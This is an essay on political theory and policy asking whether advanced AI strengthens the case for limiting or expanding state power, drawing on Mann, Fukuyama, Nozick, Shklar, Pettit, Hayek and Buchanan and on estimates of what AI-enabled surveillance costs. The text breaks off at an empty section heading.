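# Does advanced AI strengthen the case for limiting state power or for expanding it?

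## What state power is and what it means to limit it

State power is a government's ability to make decisions that bind the people in its territory and to get those decisions carried out. Political thinkers have long disagreed about how much of it a government should have and what should limit it. Liberals and libertarians have mostly worried about governments that can do too much to the people they rule. Others have worried at least as much about governments too weak to keep order, collect taxes or restrain powerful private interests. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises new concerns for both groups.

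Advanced AI can do clerical, analytical and surveillance work that used to take large staffs. A government that no longer needs those staffs can monitor more people and enforce more of its rules, which seems to be a reason to limit its power. But companies, criminals and foreign states have the technology too, and a handful of firms build the best of it, so there also seems to be a reason to expand the government's power.

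In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) think artificial general intelligence (AGI) could upset the balance of state power in either direction. They define AGI as a system that matches or beats 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. It could produce a "despotic Leviathan", a state with unprecedented means of surveillance and control, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that loses legitimacy and control as private actors gain abilities of their own. (Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.) They borrow from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the idea that free societies live in a narrow corridor between the two.

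Knowing that things could go wrong in opposite directions doesn't settle whether to limit or expand state power. It helps to break "state power" into parts first, because people who want more of it and people who want less often mean different things by the term.

### Scope and capacity

In his 2004 book *State-Building*, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama distinguishes the scope of a state from its strength. Scope is the range of activities the state takes on. In a summary of his argument on History News Network, Fukuyama orders these from basic functions such as property rights, public safety and defence, through market regulation, to industrial policy and large welfare programmes. Strength is how competently the state enforces its laws and carries out its policies in any given function. Most scholars now call this state capacity, and it depends on staff, money, information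 and skill.

A government that runs only courts, police and an army has a narrow scope. If its courts take fifteen years to settle a contract dispute, it also has low capacity. Another government might run railways, steel mills and a pension scheme, all of them badly, which would give it a broad scope but low capacity.

Fukuyama uses the distinction to argue that building up a state does not contradict the main aim of the Reagan and Thatcher years, which was to shrink what the state did. A reformer can want the state to do fewer things and do them better. Even someone who wants a very small state has reason to care about how capable it is. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes that Fukuyama found support from the free-market economist Milton Friedman, who said that privatization means nothing without the rule of law.

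Better information from AI does not by itself give a government capacity. Bullock and colleagues describe a field evaluation of a fraud detection system that a government introduced into its tax administration. The model correctly identified fraudulent firms, which inspectors confirmed did not exist. But the tax department was slow and inconsistent in following up because it had no clear process for acting on the flags.

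### Two ways for a state to be powerful

A government's capacity to get things done is different from its freedom to act without consulting anyone. The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished the two in *The autonomous power of the state* (1984), an essay that scholars still use as a starting point. He defines despotic power as the range of actions that a ruling elite can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout the territory.

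Mann's example of despotic power is a ruler he calls the Red Queen, who shouts "off with his head" and is obeyed, provided the person is at hand. Many emperors and kings had almost unlimited authority over anyone in the room but very little control over anyone out of sight. His example of infrastructural power is income tax collected at source. A modern government assesses and takes a share of people's wages without asking them or their neighbours, which no state could do before about 1850. It reaches every one of these taxpayers each month, though few of them fear execution.

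Mann argues that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, especially with industrialisation, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no overall trend. He attributes the growth partly to literacy, coinage, standard weights and measures, and faster transport and communication. None of these belongs to the state alone. Merchants and churches also learned to write, for example, so Mann denies that such techniques necessarily change the relation between a state and its society. AI looks like a natural addition to the list, and the same caution applies. A general technique strengthens whoever adopts it, and those who adopt it faster and with fewer restraints gain the most.

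The two kinds of power are separate in principle, but Mann thinks one can increase the other. As a state becomes able to reach further into daily life, it makes more binding rules, and individuals and marginal groups become more likely to experience it as despotic. A person refused a benefit or citizenship by an official's secret decision has little bargaining power, even in a democracy.

### Three kinds of limit

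Limits on the state also come in different kinds. Suppose, for example, that the police want to read a citizen's letters.

A legal limit on state power is a rule that forbids officials from doing something or sets conditions on it. For example, the law might allow an officer to open a sealed letter only with a warrant, which requires evidence of a particular crime. The officer can still physically open the letter without one, so the rule works if officers respect it or expect trouble for breaking it.

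A structural limit divides power so that one body can block or expose another. For example, police who want to open someone's mail must take their evidence to a judge whose career does not depend on the police, and a legislative committee can demand the records of every letter opened. A country can have a legal limit without a structural one. If police chiefs sign their own warrants, the law still requires a warrant, but only the police can enforce that requirement.

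A practical limit on state power comes from cost, labour or ignorance rather than from a rule. To read a letter secretly, someone has to pick it out of the mail, open it without leaving a trace, make sense of the handwriting, copy what matters and seal it again. If a country posts a million letters a day and a clerk gets through 200, reading them all would take 5,000 clerks, whom the state would have to pay and who would learn many secrets. So the police read the letters of a few suspects and leave the rest alone, though no legislature voted to protect those other letters.

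Practical limits on state power constrain dishonest officials as well as honest ones, since a corrupt police chief has no more clerks than an honest one. They also protect kidnappers as much as dissidents. Nobody enacted these limits, so they can disappear without any change in the law, for example when reading letters becomes cheaper.

### Why a limited state need not be weak

Mann sorted states into four types by their despotic and infrastructural power. A similar table of state capacity against legal and structural limits is more relevant here. The capacity side already covers practical limits, because a practical limit on a government is something it lacks the capacity to do.

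| | Weak limits | Strong limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Low capacity** | The Roman Empire: the emperor's powers were almost unlimited in principle, but the state could do little in the provinces without the help of other powerful groups | The kingdoms of medieval Europe: kings governed largely through magnates, clergy and towns that controlled their own resources |
| **High capacity** | Nazi Germany: rivals could neither stand outside the state nor escape its reach | Britain in the Second World War: a government answerable to Parliament that mobilised most of society |

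People tend to forget the bottom right cell. Mann thinks a state can lose strength by escaping limits, not only by accepting them. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some of their reach into society in exchange for despotic power, and neither mobilised its people for the war as fully as "despotically weak" Britain did. A government that has to bargain with unions, employers and members of parliament may get more cooperation from them afterwards.

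The comparison is useful but limited evidence, since Mann makes it in a parenthesis, hedged with "probably", and gives no figures there. Wartime Britain had also loosened limits on its power: the government detained some people without trial, and Parliament put off the general election until 1945. Still, a House of Commons debate brought down Neville Chamberlain's government in May 1940, when German armies were about to invade France, so the structural limit was plainly working even though the state was far from weak.

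The table shows that a state can be both strong and limited, but such a state is hard to build, and hard to keep limited when its capacity jumps. Fukuyama (2005), in *Building Democracy After Conflict*, thought that the demands of state-building and democracy promotion often contradict each other in countries coming out of war, since "the first seeks to build power, the second to limit it", and that there was no ideal way to resolve the conflict.

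A jump in capacity moves a state down the table. Even if its legal and structural limits stay the same, the state is less restrained overall because its practical limits have shrunk.

### What AI can do in late 2026

How big a jump is plausible depends on what the technology can do, and three abilities matter most. The first is working unaided for long periods. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, scores AI agents (programs that take many steps on their own towards a goal) by their "time horizon". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this as the time people need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models now finish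 tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. The second ability is reading text and recognising images in bulk. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the newsletter Latent.Space reported putting more than 20 billion tokens (fragments of words) through that OpenAI model in testing, at a price of under six dollars an hour. The third is finding flaws in software. People had publicly disclosed more than 100,000 flaws in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025. According to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the US government's own secret systems had such flaws.

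AI does less well at work that calls for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, although the newest models come close. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Government work includes both kinds of task. Matching tax records, sorting letters by subject and spotting a face in a crowd have answers that someone can check, but whether a letter is a threat or a bad joke is much harder to check, if it can be checked at all.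 A state can still act on poor judgments in large numbers, and the people being judged bear most of the consequences.

### What it takes to strengthen a case

The case for limiting or expanding state power depends on a balance of reasons, many of which have nothing to do with AI. For example, officials abused secrets long before computers existed. AI strengthens the case for a limit when it strengthens an existing reason for that limit, or when it removes something else that had restrained the state in the same way.

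The example of the letters shows how the second can happen. Someone may have accepted a loose warrant rule partly because the cost of clerks kept the police from reading much mail. Once software can read all of it, that person has a reason to want a stricter rule, even if they value privacy and public order as much as before. The argument for expansion can work the same way. Someone who saw no need for inspectors in software companies may reconsider once a company's product can find security flaws in a hospital's network.

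AI could also strengthen an argument for limiting or expanding state power without making it convincing. The effect may differ between powers, so AI could add to the reasons for limiting police power to read mail and also to the reasons for letting an agency test a dangerous model before its release. It can even add to the reasons for both expanding and limiting the same power. A government team that hunts for software flaws can fix them in the country's power grid or use them to break into citizens' phones, so AI can give more reason both to have the team and to supervise it.

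Much of the confusion comes from treating the state's power over citizens and its power over the companies that develop AI as the same thing. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) separates people, the state and enterprises as holders of power, and adds certain advanced AI systems as a fourth. The fourth is contentious, though the claim is about what these systems do in society and leaves aside whether AI has a mind or rights. One can reject it and still use the other three to distinguish a rule about opening citizens' letters, which concerns the state's power over people, from a rule about testing AI models, which concerns its power over companies.

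Mann's essay describes capitalist democracies as strong in relation to individuals and weak groups but feeble in relation to dominant ones. If that is still true, the state already has plenty of power over the letter-writer and perhaps too little over a company worth more than a trillion dollars. One could then consistently want to limit the first power more tightly and expand the second.

Power over AI developers is not fully separate from power over citizens. AI companies hold the private conversations of a very large number of people, and they sell the tools a government would use to read everyone else's. An official with the authority to give such a company orders for reasons of safety or national security may also be able to order it to hand over what its users wrote. The government would then have power over those users without the police having to search them directly.

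## Why liberals and libertarians want the state limited

Liberals, in the broad sense of the word, think that governments should leave people free to run their own lives and should obey rules themselves. Libertarians are liberals who want the state to do very little beyond protecting people and their property. Liberals and libertarians have relied on four main arguments for limiting the state. The first starts from people's rights, the second from the cruelty of officials, the third from the danger of unchecked power, and the fourth from what officials don't know and whose interests they serve. People often combine these arguments, so it is easy to miss how different their premises are. AI affects only some of those premises.

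### Rights

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke argued that people have natural rights to life, liberty and property, and that they set up governments to protect them. The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known modern version in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Roughly, it goes like this:

1. People have rights over their bodies, labour and property, and would have them without any government.
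2. Nobody may violate these rights, even to bring about something good.
3. Officials are people, and they gain no extra rights by taking office.
4. So a government may protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce their contracts, but it may do nothing more.

Most liberals reject the second premise, at least in this strict form, because they think a government may tax a rich person to save a poor one's life. But AI gives people who do accept it no reason to change their minds. Suppose a government used AI to run a state pension scheme with no waste or fraud. Nozick's objection would still apply, because he thought taxing people's earnings was on a par with forced labour, however well the scheme was run. AI can make violations easier and more common, so more depends on whether the argument is right, but it doesn't make the argument stronger or weaker.

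AI gives people new things to claim rights over. Locke thought that people who mix their labour with something in nature make it their property, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) argues that people will increasingly mix their labour with AI tools by tailoring them to their own values, files and goals. His essay, *Locke, Meet Claude*, is on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He argues that the government needs better reasons to interfere with a tool the more personal it is.

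This stretches Locke's argument, which was about unowned things, while most people who tailor an AI model rent it from the company that owns it. Nozick doubted that mixing labour with something was enough to own it, even if nobody owned it before. He asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has just wasted the juice. A Lockean might also side with the millions of people whose writing was used to train the models, whereas Frazier thinks film studios abuse copyright to keep their data from AI developers.

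Frazier's argument is stronger when he says that a government must justify stopping people from earning a living with AI, and must follow a clear process before doing so. He also allows the state a larger role than Nozick does. Locke thought nobody should take more than they could use before it spoiled, and Frazier thinks this might justify government action if a few firms hoard data or compute (the specialised chips and processing time that AI needs).

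Supporters of a "right to compute" have put a similar idea into law in Montana. The state's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, requires government restrictions on privately owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts normally reserve such a strict test for laws that burden basic rights such as free speech, and they review most business regulation much more leniently. The act gives a student with a laptop and a company with a hundred thousand chips the same protection, though the argument from self-expression fits the student much better. Because the act is an ordinary statute, a later legislature can repeal it.

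### Cruelty

The political theorist Judith Shklar thought liberals should begin with what people most need to avoid. Her essay "The Liberalism of Fear" (1989) contains something like this argument:

1. Cruelty is the worst thing people do to each other, and nobody who lives in fear of it is free.
2. Governments have the greatest means of cruelty, and some officials will always abuse them unless something stops them.
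3. So a free country needs fixed rules and divided power to stop officials from acting arbitrarily.

According to The UnPopulist's *If Eliminating Fear of the State Is a Liberal Country's First Job*, Shklar understood that people fear organised cruelty more the further they are from power. So asylum seekers and prisoners should be asked about AI well before chief executives.

AI could make the state's treatment of people less arbitrary or more so. A border officer who dislikes an asylum seeker can humiliate her or lose her file, and software won't do that out of spite. But if the software rates her as a risk and neither she nor the officer can find out why, she can't correct an error or know what to avoid next time. That is arbitrary in the way Judith Shklar feared, even if nobody meant any harm. Shklar also worried about both public agents and their "deputies". A government that buys its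 risk ratings from a company has made the company a deputy, and the rules that bind border officers may not bind the company's engineers.

On balance, AI probably strengthens Shklar's argument, because it lets officials turn their attention to people they once had no time for. But it doesn't follow that the state should be small, because courts that hear appeals and inspectors who visit prisons cost money, and Shklar would have wanted both.

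### Unchecked power

Imagine a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. Nobody is stopping him from doing anything, but few people would call him free, because the master could start interfering at any moment. The philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of freedom on cases like this in *Republicanism* (1997), and calls it freedom as non-domination. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, quotes Pettit's definition of domination, which supplies the first premise here:

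1. A person is unfree to the extent that someone can interfere in her choices with impunity and at will, whether or not they ever do.
2. A state without effective checks can do this to everyone it governs.
3. So citizens need checks on the state that they themselves control.

AI bears on this argument more directly than on the others, because the first premise is about what someone *can* do. Without a warrant rule, police could open any person's letters, but they had too few clerks to read the whole country's mail. Once software reads all of it, they dominate the whole country, even if no one has yet been harmed.

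The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how likely people are to face interference. If a government could read everyone's mail but almost certainly won't, they would say it takes away very little freedom. That seems reasonable for a government one knows well. But later governments will inherit the surveillance software, and nobody can predict with much confidence what they will do. Over a long enough period, the two views support much the same checks.

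Some philosophers think AI could make the state less dominating. Hamilton describes an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that algorithms have no will of their own, leave officials less discretion, and don't get hungry or moody. Their condition is that citizens must have equal influence over the people in charge of the algorithm, since otherwise it may just transmit its creators' will. The argument depends heavily on this condition, because software can take discretion away from many clerks and give it to whoever writes the software.

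Pettit's definition of domination covers private parties (*dominium*) as well as the state (*imperium*), and he objects to both. Hamilton applies the idea to the algorithms behind social media and digital advertising, which influence people who have almost no say over them. One of his examples is a man who has to hide his online search for an engagement ring so that targeted adverts don't give away the surprise. That case is mild, and users can leave a social network. A stronger example might be a business that has rebuilt its work around one AI model, whose maker can withdraw it or change the terms overnight. If the business has no rival model to switch to and no court to complain to, the maker has the kind of power that Pettit condemns.

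Nozick would probably see the company as an owner deciding whom to deal with, since it has used no force or fraud and the business has no right to the model. He makes an exception for the owner of the only water hole in a desert, who may not charge whatever he likes. But in his view a medical researcher who invents a cure may sell it on whatever terms he chooses, because he hasn't taken away anything that people would otherwise have had. A powerful AI model looks more like the cure. So two people who agree about limiting the state can disagree about AI companies. Pettit's followers need a state that is strong enough to check those companies and is itself subject to checks.

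### What officials don't know

The economist Friedrich Hayek is the source of the most influential argument from ignorance. It doesn't assume that officials have bad intentions.

1. Using resources well takes knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", which is spread among millions of people.
2. No central authority can gather this knowledge, partly because it changes so quickly and partly because much of it can't be turned into statistics.
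3. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without anyone having to gather it.
4. So governments should leave most economic decisions to the people on the spot.

Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) illustrates this with tin. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for the metal, the price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less tin or switch to substitutes. They don't need to know why the price rose, and hardly any of them do.

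The second premise is a claim about what is possible, so new technology could make it false. People have long hoped that computers would do this. In 1962 Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to help plan the Soviet economy, but the authorities balked at the cost. The best recent attempt to show that AI changes what is possible is *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025).

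They model a headquarters and its local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its cafés. A manager who owns her café has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she keeps the benefit if she falls out with the chain. Headquarters, on the other hand, can coordinate the cafés, which makes everyone's effort worth more. As long as the local knowledge stays in the managers' heads, it is best for them to own the cafés, much as Hayek would expect. But AI can turn what they know into data that headquarters can copy. With two managers, central ownership then does better whenever

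λ > 1 + 3α

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and α is the share of the value before coordination that she could get on her own. If she could get a fifth, coordination has to multiply the value by more than 1.6.

A headquarters with many cafés also has to keep track of them. If it has *N* cafés and can process information from only *K* of them, the condition becomes

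λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

If a chain has 100 cafés, its headquarters can handle ten of them, and α is still one fifth, coordination would have to multiply the value of effort by about 12. If AI lets headquarters handle all 100, the required multiple falls to about 1.2.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite the history of American retail. From 1987, a satellite network linked Walmart's stores to headquarters, and central staff came to decide what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retail rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. The rise fits the model, though it had other causes too and most of it happened before modern AI.

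In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb replies that the knowledge could flow the other way. He notes that headquarters has its own knowledge of things like marketing and supply chains, and that AI could give it to a café owner, who would then no longer need the chain. He also questions drawing conclusions about socialism from a model of firms. There is good reason to question this, because Walmart plans inside a market and can look up what a lorry or a tonne of tin costs, which a planner who had abolished markets couldn't do.

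Simulations haven't settled the question. In Fernández Salguero's *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), a computer planner beat a simulated market in all fifteen test worlds, each an economy of 150 sectors. The planner's average loss, a combined score for things like unmet needs and inequality, was about 0.10 in the ten main worlds, against 0.31 for the market. But he warns that the design favours the planner. The planner knows which industries supply which, while the firms don't use that information. In a typical world, about 41% of sectors have no firm. The simulation also sets the planner's violations of rights to zero, so it can't test Nozick's worry.

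Hayek's defenders have two replies. The much weaker one is that a lot of knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it without being able to put it into words. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a borrower asks for more time. She couldn't list the cues, but AI learns from examples and doesn't need a list. The essay acknowledges that Michael Polanyi, the philosopher who made tacit knowledge famous, used driving as an example, and that cars now drive themselves. It maintains that reading people is different in kind, but that is a risky bet when AI is improving this fast.

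The better reply is that some of the knowledge doesn't exist until somebody tries something in a market. Sony's surveys showed no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, and most of the company opposed making one. Its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. More data about what people wanted wouldn't have helped, because they only came to want it once it existed. A planner with AI could run experiments too, but it would choose which ones to run, and almost everybody around Morita would have turned his down. In a market, many people can try things without the planner's permission.

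AI seems to weaken Hayek's case against planning particular things, such as where to put hospital beds or how to route freight, but his case against planning a whole economy still looks strong. One reader of the Cosmos essay objected that even if complete planning is impossible, governments could still do ten times as much as they do now and cause a lot of damage. That should worry a libertarian who relied mainly on Hayek, but one who relied on Nozick has no reason to change their view.

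Hayek's argument against centralisation may apply to companies too. In *Would AI-enabled communism work* (Khaleej Times, 2023), the economist Daron Acemoglu asks whether we should still expect markets to keep information dispersed when the corporations leading AI are centralising it.

### What officials want

Even if AI told officials everything they needed to know, they might not use the knowledge for the public's benefit. This is the concern of public choice theory, which studies politicians and bureaucrats with the same assumptions economists make about everyone else. Its most famous exponent was the economist James Buchanan, and his case for limits goes something like this:

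1. People in government care about their own votes, budgets and careers, much as people in business care about profits.
2. Most voters have little reason to watch them closely, while lobbyists have a lot.
3. So a constitution should limit officials on the assumption that they will use their powers for themselves.

In *The Power to Tax* (1980), Buchanan and Geoffrey Brennan treated the government as a monopolist that wants as much revenue as it can get. They concluded that citizens might be better off with an inefficient tax system, full of things the government can't tax, because it caps how much the government can take. On this view AI that closes every loophole is a danger. The better information that weakens Hayek's argument therefore strengthens Buchanan's, since officials who know more can also take more. Many officials are a lot more public-spirited than the theory assumes, but Buchanan's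 point was that constitutions should be built for the ones who aren't. (Some libertarians, who favour what they call state capacity libertarianism, think this tradition undervalues what a competent state does for markets.)

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns against regulation, reasons much like Buchanan about AI. Its *Misalignment by design* describes the main danger as "government becoming more powerful through AI". The institute argues that once officials can cheaply monitor and classify people, they will be under immense pressure to do it. The administrative state, meaning the agencies that write and enforce most rules, could run on AI and repeat its mistakes on a new scale.

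The second part of *Misalignment by design* extends this argument to government money. The institute says subsidies and procurement contracts are forms of control because a government that pays for AI will want to shape it. It also fears that plans to share the gains from AI would make people dependent on whoever distributes those gains. In *Welcome to the Machine*, a longer report for the institute, Crews (2026) calls schemes to control AI "progressive tools to control society".

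The warning about capacity is sound, and the part about subsidies usefully corrects the idea that industrial policy is a hands-off alternative to regulation. But the institute's argument doesn't justify its conclusion that the government should mostly leave commercial AI alone. The argument best supports strict limits on the government's own use of AI. Whether companies need rules as well depends on what they can do to people, and the institute relies on liability, property rights and competition to protect them without showing that these would be enough.

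### Dean Ball and the "crisis" of classical liberalism

Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, accepts much of this and still wants some regulation. He explains why in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, a May 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He calls himself a conservative and also a classical liberal, which to him means roughly a libertarian who takes the state's basic jobs seriously. He considers the state a "tragic necessity", something people must put up with because no civilisation can do without it. He opposes almost all AI regulation, including rules on algorithmic discrimination and misinformation.

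Ball makes an exception for catastrophes that people could cause by misusing AI, such as a cyberattack on hospitals and power plants. He argues that defence is one of the main reasons for having a state at all, and that companies have too little reason to prevent such disasters. If someone used an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage, a company worth $800 billion (his figure at the time) could never pay for it. Nozick could accept some of this, because he allowed people to prohibit others from imposing serious risks on them, provided they compensated those disadvantaged by the prohibition.

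Ball's most distinctive reason is that the national security agencies will step in whatever libertarians say, and may try to keep the best AI for themselves. So he would rather define the state's role narrowly now, and he wants private institutions to mediate between the government and the AI companies. The argument is shrewd, but it depends on those institutions staying independent, and a follower of Buchanan would expect both the agencies and the companies to try to capture them.

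In the long run, Ball hopes for a much smaller government. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the federal government had about 1,000 employees when the United States was founded, and that the ideal after AGI might be closer to that than to today's government. AI would do the technocratic work, and politicians would make the political decisions. But a state with few staff isn't necessarily limited. If software still assesses taxes, inspects factories and checks benefit claims, the government's scope is as wide as before and its capacity is probably higher. Ball's small government would need stricter legal and structural limits than the large one it replaced.

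Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* raises a different problem with Ball's view. Ball, a classical liberal, is intrigued by the idea that AI might take over the core functions of the state, which the author finds odd in someone who distrusts top-down projects. Classical liberals tell governments to leave private industry alone because they think competition makes everyone richer and intervention leads towards tyranny. But some leaders of the AI industry now predict a "permanent underclass". The author claims that many in the industry also believe they are building an instrument of world government, similar to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If they are right, laissez-faire could lead to what classical liberals want to prevent.

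Ball replied that he doesn't think a singleton is likely. He finds the Industrial Revolution a better precedent, since nobody could have predicted how it would remake the world, and much of it was imposed on people, though it turned out well. He thinks a reasonable person at the time could have opposed it, and he isn't sure what a classical liberal should have thought of it.

Without a singleton, Compact's dilemma is much less severe. Several competing companies can do a lot of harm, but they aren't a world government. If one company came to rule the world, the arguments for limiting states would apply to it too. Even Nozick, who would let a company refuse to sell its model, would say that an organisation claiming the sole right to use force had become a state and could legitimately do no more than protect people's rights.

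The Industrial Revolution, though, is an awkward precedent for someone who opposes almost all regulation. Britain appointed its first factory inspectors in 1833, and many of the gains that make the period look good in hindsight reached workers only after governments had expanded this kind of regulation.

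## How AI lowers the cost of watching people

Shklar's and Pettit's arguments for limiting the state both become more pressing when officials can watch more people, and how many they can watch has always depended partly on cost. American police, for example, have long been free to follow anyone along a public street without a warrant. Few people had to worry about this, because following someone takes so much work. AI could change that without any change in the law:

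1. Much of people's privacy rested on practical limits rather than legal ones.
2. AI removes many of those limits.
3. So a law that stays the same protects people less than it used to.

Samuel Alito, a US Supreme Court justice, wrote in 2012 that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". If AI removes those practical protections, lawmakers shouldn't necessarily restore all the privacy people lose, since people may have had too much or too little before.

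### Following one person

Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what it would cost the FBI to track a suspect for 28 days. An average agent costs about $50 an hour in pay and benefits. A suspect can easily notice or lose a lone agent, so they assumed that following someone secretly takes five agents.

| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
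|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50 | $33,600 |
| Two agents in one car | $105 | $70,560 |
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper on the suspect's car, with two agents following the signal | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location of the suspect's phone, from the phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

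Following a person with five cars costs 770 times as much as tracking them with a GPS device. In 2012 the FBI was using about 3,000 GPS devices to track people. Following those people in person would have taken 15,000 agents, more than the bureau had.

Bankston and Soltani suggest that courts should treat a new technique as an invasion of privacy if it is at least ten times cheaper than the one before. GPS tracking easily meets this test, but beepers don't. Some would object that the rule punishes police efficiency. Bankston and Soltani reply that they welcome efficiency, but not a huge jump in police power with no new legal constraint to prevent abuse. They admit that the number ten is somewhat arbitrary. A bigger problem is that they compare each technique only with the one before. Five new techniques in a row could each make tracking five times cheaper, and so 3,125 times cheaper in total,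 without any of them meeting the test.

Their figures also leave out the cost of looking at the results. Collecting information was already cheap by 2014, but somebody still had to study the dots on the map, listen to the recordings and read the messages. That labour was the main practical limit left, and AI removes it.

### Reading everyone's messages

Suppose a country has 100 million adults, and each of them writes 5,000 tokens a day in messages, emails and posts. That is about 3,750 words, probably a lot more than most people write, and it takes a person about 15 minutes to read. Reading all of it would take 25 million hours a day, which is full-time work for about 3 million people. At $20 an hour, their wages would total $500 million a day.

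Software would have to process 500 billion tokens a day. At $0.10 per million tokens, that would cost $50,000, one ten-thousandth of the cost of the human readers. Google charged that price in 2025 for text fed into Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its small models. Better models cost more. OpenAI's list price for GPT-5 at its release in August 2025 was $1.25 per million input tokens, which would make the cost $625,000 a day, or $228 million a year. The software's answers would cost extra, but not much if it wrote only about the people it flagged, and only a line or two about each. A large country's intelligence agencies could easily afford this.

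The government still has to get hold of the messages. Many people use apps with end-to-end encryption, so not even the company running the app can read what they write. AI makes messages cheaper to read, but that doesn't help the government get past the encryption. It does make the rules about who may obtain data more important, because officials who have the data no longer need many clerks to use it.

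### False alarms

One objection is that AI makes too many mistakes for this to be useful. Suppose 1,000 of the 100 million adults are plotting an attack, and the software flags 99% of the plotters and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one in a hundred people on the list would be a plotter. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and it arises whenever the target is very rare.

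False alarms are a serious problem for anyone trying to catch terrorists, and a much worse one if the government runs the software every day and it flags 100,000 new innocent people each time. But a single pass would still cut the number of people to investigate from 100 million to about 101,000. Spending ten hours on each would keep about 500 investigators busy for a year. A second check that wrongly flagged only 1% of the innocent people would leave about 1,000 of them, alongside nearly as many real plotters. This assumes that the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, which is doubtful if both rely on the same messages.

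False alarms are also little comfort to people who fear the state, because the police might search the homes of the 100,000 innocent people flagged. And the base-rate problem almost disappears when the government is looking for something common. Suppose it wants a list of its critics, and 10 million adults have criticised it. The same software that is bad at finding terrorists would find 9.9 million of these critics and wrongly flag about 90,000 other people, so it would be right about 99% of the people on the list.

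According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Congress Can Ensure AI Doesn’t Turbocharge Mass Surveillance* (2026), US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is acquiring services that can use machine learning to scan social media for negative posts about the agency. The services can then build profiles of the people who wrote them, including their addresses, employers and possible relatives. The group campaigns for tighter surveillance law, but it quotes a specific list of these details.

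### Chilling effects

People who think someone is watching may change what they do even if nobody ever punishes them, which lawyers call a chilling effect. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for this effect by counting monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and dirty bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising until June 2013, when newspapers began to publish documents about mass surveillance that Edward Snowden, a contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Views then dropped by more than a fifth, and the trend turned downwards.

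Reading an encyclopaedia is legal, and voters who want to judge a government's policy on terrorism have good reason to read about it. But Snowden's disclosures may not explain all of the drop in reading about terrorism that followed them. Two men bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013, so interest in terrorism may have been unusually high that spring and fallen back anyway. The bombing would explain a sudden drop better than a lasting change in the trend.

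Penney's study is about the effect of publicity, because people can't react to surveillance they haven't heard of. A government could take this as a reason for more secrecy. AI probably makes people react more strongly once they know. In 2013, people who had heard about mass collection could still tell themselves that no analyst would ever look at their data. That is much harder to believe when software reads everything.

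### Why police want wide collection

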